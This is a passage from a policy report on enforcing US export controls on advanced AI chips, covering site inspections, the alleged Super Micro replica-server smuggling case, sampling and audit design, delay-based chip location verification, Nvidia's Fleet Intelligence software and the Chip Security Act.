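The same rule abolished a scheme under which approved data centres had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The new reports cover what exporters sent and need not include serial numbers. To learn what the data centres still hold, BIS would have to ask the operators again or obtain Malaysia's figures. The two governments could compare American sales reports with Malaysian import and power reports, which different companies write.

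### Approved sales to China

People can also mistake a licence for evidence that chips have shipped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee listed nearly 900,000 chips as approved for Chinese companies, about a quarter of what those companies had asked to buy, but the orders were still marked "not shipped" in November.

After approval, the buyer has to confirm and pay for the order, and the seller has to find the chips and meet the Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions, including the 50% cap and the laboratory test. The Chinese government can then refuse the goods, as it did in 2025, when it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the US government had allowed sales again. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, so many of the approved chips may never ship.

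Counting approvals as deliveries would overstate China's computing power. If all 900,000 approved chips were H200s, the mistake would add 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025. Export filings and the laboratories' records would give the number of chips delivered.

Approvals could also make smuggled chips harder to identify. While the approved orders remain unshipped, an H200 in a Chinese data centre is unlikely to be licensed. If deliveries begin, the owner of a smuggled H200 could claim that it was licensed, and an inspector would need the serial numbers of the licensed shipments to disprove this. BIS could ask the testing laboratory to record those numbers.

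## Inspecting sites and choosing how many to visit

Documents and serial-number lists show where chips should be, but inspectors still have to visit to check whether the chips are there and whether the machines are real. In the largest American chip-smuggling prosecution so far, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working copies of servers and showed them first to the manufacturer's auditors and then to a US official.

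### A visit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing sites based on risk and the company's past compliance, with both scheduled and unannounced visits. Before a scheduled visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs showing when the chips arrived. It also sends the names and credentials of the people who will accompany the inspectors.

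At the site, the inspectors check those credentials, count the servers and compare the count with the inventory. Then they pick some machines at random and examine them. They should make the selection only after they arrive, because a company that knew it in advance would need to have only those machines in place. They take photographs that record the time and location, copy the matching inventory entries, and write a report that lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

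Inspectors can examine a machine in several ways, some of which are much easier to defeat than others.

| Test | What a cheat needs to pass it |
|---|---|
| Read the serial number on the case | A copied or transferred sticker |
| Open the case and look at the accelerators | Convincing dummy parts, or broken chips |
| Switch the server on and have it list its chips | A working computer with altered software |
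| Have each chip sign a random number | The real chip, or a connection to it |

The last test uses a secret cryptographic key that is unique to each advanced accelerator. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the chipmaker's records show which chip produced the signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for quick screening and signatures for confirmation. The inspector should disconnect the server from every network before sending the number. Otherwise, a small computer inside a hollow case could forward the number to the real server in China and return that server's signature.

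Servers in boxes are harder to test than servers in racks. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, so inspectors at a warehouse need either a suitable power connection or a nearby data centre that will run the sampled servers.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all types of controlled exports, according to Grunewald's proposal *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (August 2026 or earlier). A single Export Control Officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which are four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026. Grunewald thinks that AI chips get very few routine checks.

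The federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. The servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks of that year in the Super Micro case were worth more than four times as much. Congress then raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026 and earmarked some of the money for enforcing semiconductor controls, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. The Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. This figure covers the whole bureau, including licensing, so it is not directly comparable with the $122 million. Avellar and Grunewald expect that BIS would still be short of resources even with the full amount.

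### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, a court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. They allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped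 them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. By the last quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year, it was already the manufacturer's eleventh most profitable customer, with about $99.7 million in revenue that quarter, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

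As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China.

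Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were gone by then and that the defendants had put thousands of replicas in their place. One auditor was away from the site during an inspection, "entertaining himself" at Company-1's expense, according to the indictment as quoted by The Next Web.

The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas again in December, when the Commerce Department came to verify that the servers were where Company-1 had said. A surveillance recording dated 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, reportedly shows Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions, according to EconoTimes.

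EconoTimes also gives the most specific figure for the August audit, a recorded count of 2,107 servers. In its announcement, the Justice Department said only that there were "thousands" of replicas, which is consistent with that count but doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI's estimate that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips would mean roughly 10,000 eight-chip servers at an average of $250,000 each. At that price, 2,107 servers would cost about $530 million, close to the value of the spring shipments, so the auditors may have been checking that batch. If they were meant to check everything Company-1 had bought, a count of 2,107 should have prompted them to ask where the other four-fifths were.

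Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plea on 10 October, so he must have entered it before then. The agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. The court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027.

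Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. News reports first gave his trial date as November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court postponed the trial to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no court has decided what Liaw knew.

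Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. The Justice Department is investigating the company over alleged smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

### What would have exposed the replicas

The replicas did not work, so trying to switch one on would have exposed it. If the defendants had replaced every server, testing a single machine would have been enough. The inspectors seem to have relied on labels and appearance, which the replicas were built to imitate.

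Checking credentials might also have caught Sun. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors get the names of company representatives in advance and compare them with the people who turn up. A law firm could have told the inspector by phone that it employed nobody called Willy Sun, though a firm that was part of the scheme could have vouched for him.

Inspectors can also examine the stickers for signs that someone has removed them. This is less reliable than a power test, since a careful smuggler could print new stickers instead of moving old ones.

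Shorter notice would have made the staging harder. If moving a label takes five minutes, two people working without a break would need about 88 hours to relabel 2,107 servers, and could do fewer than 600 in a day. But the defendants allegedly had many of the replicas ready from the August audit, and a smuggler who expects surprise visits can keep a warehouse permanently prepared.

Covert observation avoids this problem. In the case against Fanyue Gong, an undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. But such operations need a lead and suit criminal investigations better than routine checks.

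Super Micro should have been well placed to find the replicas, because a manufacturer has the serial numbers of what it shipped and its engineers know what its servers look like inside. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. But the prosecutors' account suggests that compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, and that senior people then pressed them to release the servers. Better tests would not have helped if Liaw and Chang could choose the auditor and overrule the result.

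Nvidia inspects some customers too, including Megaspeed. On 30 November 2026, it announced a new compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board, according to EconoTimes. Reporting to the board could matter in a case like Super Micro's, but Liaw sat on Super Micro's board. A manufacturer could protect its auditors better by letting them stop shipments without the sales side being able to overrule them, and by sending their findings to BIS and management at the same time.

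### How many machines to test

Inspectors can't switch on every server at a large site, so they have to test a sample. If a site has many more servers than the inspectors test, then

chance of finding at least one problem = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

where p is the share of servers that are missing or fake, r is the chance that an inspector recognises a problem when examining that machine, and n is the number of machines in the random sample.

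If 10% of the servers are missing and an inspector always notices an empty space, the chance of finding no gap in a random sample of 29 listed positions is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. The inspector therefore has a just over 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If the smuggler has filled the gaps with replicas and the inspector recognises a replica only one time in five, the chance of detecting a missing server at each position falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of detecting at least one in the sample falls to about 44%.

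The table shows how many machines an inspector would need to examine for a 95% chance of finding a problem.

| Share missing or fake | If the inspector recognises every one | If the inspector recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 50% | 5 | 29 |
| 100% | 1 | 14 |

The size of the site hardly affects these numbers. At a site with 200 servers, 20 of them missing, the inspector would need to check 27 instead of 29. At a site with 20,000 servers and the same share missing, the number is still 29, so large sites require much less inspection work per chip. However, 10% of 20,000 is 2,000 servers, and an inspector who wants to catch a loss of 200 there needs to check about 300.

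Improving the test is usually better than enlarging the sample. If a power test takes half an hour, 29 tests take about two working days. Glancing at 149 machines to make up for poor recognition might take less time, but the calculation for 149 assumes that each glance is an independent chance to notice something wrong. An inspector who accepts one replica will probably accept others identical to it, so those glances are not independent.

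In the extreme case, one inspector in five recognises every replica and the other four recognise none. The chance of detection with a sample of 29 is then one-fifth of 95%, or 19%, and a larger sample could never raise it above 20%. The true figure for visual checks would probably be between 19% and 44%. A test that checks a signature produced by the chip avoids this problem because it does not depend on the inspector's ability to recognise a replica by sight.

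### How many sites to visit

Even a perfect test only works at sites that inspectors visit. Grunewald proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and supervise. The auditors would visit data centres at random, check that the number of servers matched expectations, and inspect a few servers closely. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

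Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so an annual cost of $2.5 million works out to about $3,000 per inspection. If that $2.5 million is 0.005% of the purchase value of a million chips, the chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each.

The number of sites follows from the 420 visits that auditors would make in six months. If they visit equally large sites at random, and may return to the same one, then

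chance that a site gets at least one visit ≈ 1 − e^(−visits ÷ sites)

To reach 95%, each site needs three visits on average, so 420 visits can cover about 140 sites, averaging 7,100 chips each. If the auditors instead visit each site at most once, 420 visits can cover 95% of about 440 sites, averaging 2,300 chips each. The 95% figure is therefore plausible if the chips are in a few hundred data centres, but too optimistic if thousands of small companies own them.

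A fixed rotation covers more sites than random visits because it wastes no visits on repeats, but an owner who has just been inspected knows that the chips can safely leave. If visits are random, the same site could be inspected again at any time.

The choice is harder when sites differ in size. Suppose auditors make 420 random visits in six months to sites that hold a million chips in total. Twenty large sites hold 40,000 chips each, or 80% of the total, and 400 small sites hold 500 each.

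| How auditors divide the visits | Large site gets a visit | Small site gets a visit | Random chip's site gets a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among sites | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| In proportion to chips | almost 100% | 19% | 84% |
| To cover the most chips | 99% | 55% | 90% |

In the third row, each large site gets about five visits and each small one slightly less than one. This allocation does best for a chip chosen at random, but if smugglers know that small sites get fewer visits, they will buy through those sites, where the chance of a visit is 55%. The description of an auditing scheme should therefore include the chance of detection at the least-visited sites as well as the average. Inspectors could also make extra visits to new buyers and to buyers whose orders grow quickly, as Company-1's did.

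Grunewald's 95% also depends on how likely each visit is to expose the replicas. If that chance is only 44%, three visits on average would give about a 73% chance of detection in six months. Auditors would need about 158 visits a month to get back to 95%, and even that would fail if the same replicas fooled them every time.

Smugglers can also move a lot of hardware in six months. With three random visits in that time, the average wait for the next one is nearly nine weeks, and the chance of a visit in any three-week period is about 29%. Auditors on that schedule would probably not have visited while the $510 million worth of servers were leaving. They could still have exposed the scheme in time to prevent later orders, and buyers who expected to be exposed might not have tried to divert the servers.

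The cost estimate is much less sensitive to its assumptions. A fee of $3,000 would pay for perhaps one inspector for a day or two, plus modest travel. Two inspectors working for three days at $1,500 a day each, plus $3,000 for travel, would cost $12,000. That would raise the annual bill to about $10 million per million chips, or 0.02% of their price. Grunewald considers $2.5 million an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. That figure looks too low if inspections include power tests, but even ten times that would add a negligible amount to the price of a chip.

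Covering two million chips would take 1,680 visits a year, which is more than BIS could make itself and more than all the end-use checks it now makes for all goods. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that a team of three could set up the auditing programme in two to five months and that BIS would need six to 14 people to run it.

### Who the auditor works for

The importer would choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports missing chips would probably lose a client. Grunewald proposes that BIS approve each auditor's plan and penalise auditors who don't carry it out. But an auditor can follow the plan exactly, count 2,107 cases and still avoid looking inside them.

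The smuggler also has far more money at stake than the auditor. A smuggler who makes $10,000 on each of 2,000 servers earns $20 million, thousands of times the fee for a visit. An auditing firm would earn more from honest work only if cheating put its accreditation, and with it all its other clients, at risk.

Super Micro's history with its financial auditors shows both the value and the weakness of auditors paid by the client. Ernst & Young resigned mid-audit in October 2024 because it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that Super Micro soon hired a replacement, and that a one-member special committee concluded that there was no evidence of fraud and that the facts did not support the resignation. The resignation was public because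 Super Micro is a listed company. If an export auditor resigned from a private company in Malaysia, BIS might never learn why unless its rules required the auditor to explain.

BIS could remove much of the conflict by assigning auditors to importers itself and paying them from a common fee. It could also have its own officers repeat a random share of the visits. Repeating 5% of 840 visits would mean 42 repeat visits a year, and an auditor who falsely passed 20 sites would have about a 64% chance of having at least one rechecked. Repeating 10% would raise the chance to 88%. The officers would have to arrive soon after the auditor, so that the owner could not claim that the chips had left in the meantime.

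Grunewald lists manufacturers, accounting firms and testing companies among the potential auditors. Manufacturers know the equipment best, but a server maker that audited its own customers would be in the same position as Super Micro in August 2025. It would be safer for manufacturers to supply the serial numbers and test equipment, and for someone who does not profit from further sales to decide whether a site passes.

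### The host country's consent

A BIS officer can inspect a foreign data centre only if the host government allows it. A private auditor would enter under a contract with the owner, which avoids a diplomatic request for every visit. But the host government could still refuse visas, or treat the auditors as agents of a foreign state and bar them from sites that serve its ministries. Local audit firms would meet less resistance, but the government could pressure them more easily.

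BIS has some leverage before a sale. Grunewald suggests that it could make an audit a condition of export licences, or exempt audited exports from the licence requirement. The requirement that took effect for five countries in November 2026 would make either approach possible there. Buyers with American parent companies need no licence in those countries, so BIS would have to make an audit a condition of their exemption too. Once chips have arrived, a buyer who refuses an inspection mainly risks losing future supplies, which would do little to deter someone who planned to sell the chips and close the company.

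Host governments also have their own investigators and evidence. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was investigating possible false declarations involving server purchases, and complained that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. Super Micro says it has been responsive (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports both statements). American companies that want foreign governments to let inspectors in would help their case by answering those governments' questions.

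### Asking for chips back

Inspectors could avoid travelling to sites by having owners send chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a register of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

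A warehouse of replicas would not have helped Company-1 meet such a request. It would have had to retrieve particular chips from working servers in China and bring them back within two days. This is possible for one or two chips, since the flight from southern China to Bangkok takes only about three hours, but much harder for 29 at once. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established carrier such as DHL or FedEx, whose records would show where the parcel was sent from.

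The sampling formula applies to these requests too. If 1% of the registered chips in a country were missing, BIS would need to make 299 requests to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Some honest owners would miss the deadline. If 2% did, 299 requests would produce about six false alarms and roughly three real ones, so BIS would have to inspect after each failure before accusing anyone.

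The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip with a transferred serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective and less invasive than a visit. Nobody has tried it for export controls, and it depends on a register that BIS does not have.

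## Inspecting from a distance

Inspectors can learn something about a data centre without travelling there or having its chips sent to them. Staff can show the machines on camera, the chips can send signed reports about themselves, and servers elsewhere can measure how quickly the chips respond.

### Photographs and video

A photograph shows only that equipment with certain labels was in front of a camera. The location recorded in the file usually comes from satellite navigation, which is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking GPS signals as low as $200.

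Live video is better evidence, because the auditor can ask for things that the staff could not have prepared. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In one, the data centre installs fixed cameras, each with a digital certificate that shows which camera the footage came from. Every camera is in view of another, so anyone who tampers with one is recorded. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor tells them what to do, such as open a particular rack, read out serial numbers or hold up a code the auditor has just sent. A walkthrough needs no installation, but it shows the site only during the call.

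Both versions cost less than a visit, but the cameras may be a problem. The tamper-proof models that nuclear inspectors use are not on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they suggest records place and time.

The main risk is that a synthetic feed replaces the real one while the auditor watches. Avellar and Grunewald would counter this with unscripted requests and an encrypted stream that the auditor controls. They also suggest borrowing a nuclear system that combines cameras with laser scanners, since a cheat would have to fool both at once. But even with genuine video, an auditor can't tell a working server from a replica like those in the Super Micro case. The auditor could link the video to the chips by having staff cut the power to one server while the chips it supposedly contains are responding to signed challenges. If the responses continue,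 the chips are somewhere else.

### Signed reports from the chip

The secret key that identifies a chip to an on-site inspector can also identify it remotely. Nvidia fuses this key into Blackwell chips at manufacture and does not expose it to software or the host computer. The chip signs a report on its state, and Nvidia's verification service checks the signature. Remote checking costs very little because the hardware already exists.

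*5G CATS* notes that a chip's signed report does not prove where the chip is. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen produces the same valid signature as it would in Kuala Lumpur. The signature also proves the chip's identity only if the key stays inside the chip. Most accelerators cannot exchange the messages themselves, so the server's CPU does it for them, and designers have to make sure that the CPU can pass on signatures but not create them.

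Operators can also use signed reports to mislead by omission. An operator that has diverted 2,000 of its 10,000 accelerators can still send 8,000 accurate signed reports, and an inspector without a register of the chips would not notice that 2,000 were missing.

### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification measures how long a signed reply takes to arrive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later document that builds on the Brass and Aarne study of the same title, describes roughly the following procedure.

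1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it. The number is new each time, so nobody can record a reply in advance.
3. The landmark measures the time between sending and receiving. It repeats this about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion only makes a trip longer.
4. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle around itself.
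5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

The conversion in the fourth step is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 8 milliseconds, it is within 800 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would need at least 26 milliseconds.

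That circle includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but no part of China. That is enough for an export control officer who wants to rule out China, but a treaty inspector who needs to know which country's total the chip belongs to would want a closer landmark. For example, a reply to Kuala Lumpur in 1 millisecond would put the chip in Malaysia.

Real messages travel more slowly than light in a straight fibre, since cables bend and routers take time. Inspectors can time messages between landmarks to learn how far a message normally gets in a given time, then draw tighter circles. These are more precise but are not physical limits. IAPS warns that a well-resourced cheat with private, uncongested fibre could make a chip seem closer than it is. But even over a radio link, where signals travel at the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, a reply that reaches Singapore within 8 milliseconds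 of the request could come from at most 1,200 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong would take over 17 milliseconds. Inspectors who receive the faster reply in Singapore can therefore rule out that the chip is in China without relying on the tighter circles.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows by 500 kilometres. The landmark's operator can subtract that time only if they are sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

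### Slow replies and silent chips

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, because nothing can remove the time the signal takes to travel. A slow reply can still come from a nearby chip, since congestion, a detour or a deliberate pause can all add delay. For example, a chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, might take 30 milliseconds to answer because its internet provider routes traffic through another country. That reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes Hong Kong. An honest owner with a slow connection would have to find a faster route or a closer landmark, or accept a visit.

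Slow replies will be common in a large system. If officials test a million chips every day and one honest reply in a thousand is too slow, they will get 1,000 false alarms a day. Requiring three failures in a row would cut that to about one every three years if the failures were independent, but they often aren't, because a damaged cable can slow every chip in a building for days. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and checking the network route before anyone opens an investigation.

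Chips that are switched off or in transit cannot answer at all. This is a serious weakness, because in most of the prosecuted schemes the servers allegedly left for China before the declared user had installed them. A chip in a warehouse, a broken chip and a chip in China behind a firewall all look the same to a landmark. (So does one in an undeclared data centre, though satellite images might reveal the building.)

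Officials could require owners to connect each chip within, say, 60 days of delivery and to report resales, breakdowns and retirements. They would then know which chips should be responding, and could treat a missing response as evidence of possible diversion. Under this rule, the lack of responses from Company-1's servers would probably have alerted officials within months, long before anyone had to judge whether the machines in the warehouse were real.

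### Accuracy and cost

The published accuracy figures come from tests on ordinary internet computers. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, researchers in 2022 used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometres, and a 2024 study achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. The European figure is a median error, so half of the estimates were off by more than that. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 but give no accuracy figure for it.

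An error of 100 kilometres matters far more across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, than between Malaysia and China. A signal's round trip across the strait adds as little as 1.3 milliseconds, which an ordinary router delay could hide. Regulators would need many more landmarks there, or antennas at the data centres to receive satellite signals that are harder to fake than GPS.

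Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million in total over several years, presumably because its scheme only has to rule out restricted countries and so needs fewer landmarks. Even the highest estimate works out to less than $2 a year for each of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

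### Using anomalies to trigger visits

Avellar and Grunewald rate the remote methods alongside physical inspection.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | In use already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Something similar |
| Walkthrough directed by the auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Something similar |
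| Reply-time measurement | High | Not invasive | No |

They propose using the methods in layers. Reply times would provide a continuous first check, video would occasionally confirm the results, and inspectors would save visits for high-risk exports and for sites where something looked wrong. This would suit an agency like BIS, which is short of inspectors.

The "high" rating for reply times seems right for chips already installed and connected, but much too generous for chips on their way to a buyer. It also assumes that the landmarks are trustworthy, since anyone who controlled several could report false times. If inspectors visited only after anomalies, a smuggler would only need to avoid causing one, so inspectors should keep making some visits at random.

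### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could infer which country a chip was in from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Its accuracy was comparable to that of other internet-based methods, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia was more guarded in public, telling Tom's Hardware that the software would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory" (*Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*).

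The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program streams readings to a cloud service. Nvidia says the service can also confirm cryptographically that chips are genuine and correctly configured. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that this confirmation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For the H100s and H200s involved in most of the smuggling prosecutions, Nvidia would have to rely on readings from a program that the customer controls.

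At first, customers could decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs therefore thought it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control. But in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require the software from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

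On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. During audits, they will use the software to show BIS where their chips are, and Nvidia will continue to inspect sites in person. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid. It had also disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

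Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, under 1.5% of the 7 million. The new requirement should raise that share considerably. It will be most useful against diversion by companies that run genuine data centres but might divert some of their chips, as Megaspeed allegedly did. A front company that never intends to switch the servers on won't install the software, so Nvidia would have to treat a missing installation as a warning and stop further deliveries.

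### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act may soon make some form of checking compulsory. It is one of three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence act. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress had not released the final text by 4 December 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

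The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough on their own. The bill's sponsors described it as requiring location verification, according to the press release reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording, apparently from the original bill, that did require "mechanisms that implement location verification". The committee's version leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, which could accept companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

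Another provision, which may matter more, would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. If the Commerce Department chose reply-time measurement, companies would have to explain why a chip had stopped replying. The department would also gain the power to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not be required to do so. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, and the problem of silent chips supports her argument.

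The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement, and the committee's version allows a year. It also allows two years for a study of stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's decision later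 that month to impose its own software on foreign customers makes his account more believable.

### A 5G radio beside the processor

*5G CATS*, a proposal from engineers at Texas A&M University, would remove the server and the public internet from the measurement. It puts a 5G radio, a cryptographic unit and a switch in the same package as the accelerator. A licensed phone company would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre. The verifier sends a random challenge through that cell, and the chip returns a sealed reply that names the cell. The verifier then checks the name against the phone company's records to rule out an imitation cell in another country.

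The proposal addresses a problem with every timing method. To avoid rejecting honest chips, a verifier must accept replies almost as slow as the slowest honest one. A cheat can use the gap between that threshold and the fastest honest reply to relay messages from elsewhere, and each millisecond allows a relay of 100 kilometres. In the engineers' simulation, the gap was about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary 5G network, enough to hide a relay of more than 3,900 kilometres. A low-latency version of 5G reduced the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres.

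The engineers then simulated the relays. The low-latency network rejected 27% of replies relayed across 150 kilometres, 99% at 250 kilometres and all of them at 300 kilometres or more. Ordinary 5G rejected only 0.4% at 1,000 kilometres, so it would almost never detect a chip in Hong Kong that was falsely declared to be in Taipei, about 800 kilometres away.

The switch lets the chip compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, which each successful check renews. An earlier design would have permanently disabled a chip after one failed check. When the engineers applied that rule to their simulated low-latency results, it shut down 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With permits, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. The verifier flags a chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. This test caught all 20 chips behind a 100-kilometre relay and 14 of 20 behind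 a 50-kilometre relay.

Nobody has built the system. The simulation had one chip per cell and no other traffic, while a real cell might serve thousands of chips. It also left out the check against the phone company's records. The design could not help with the millions of accelerators already sold, because the radio has to be inside the package. Adding it to new chips might also take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a different on-chip device, which counts computations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

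### Privacy, security holes and lost sales

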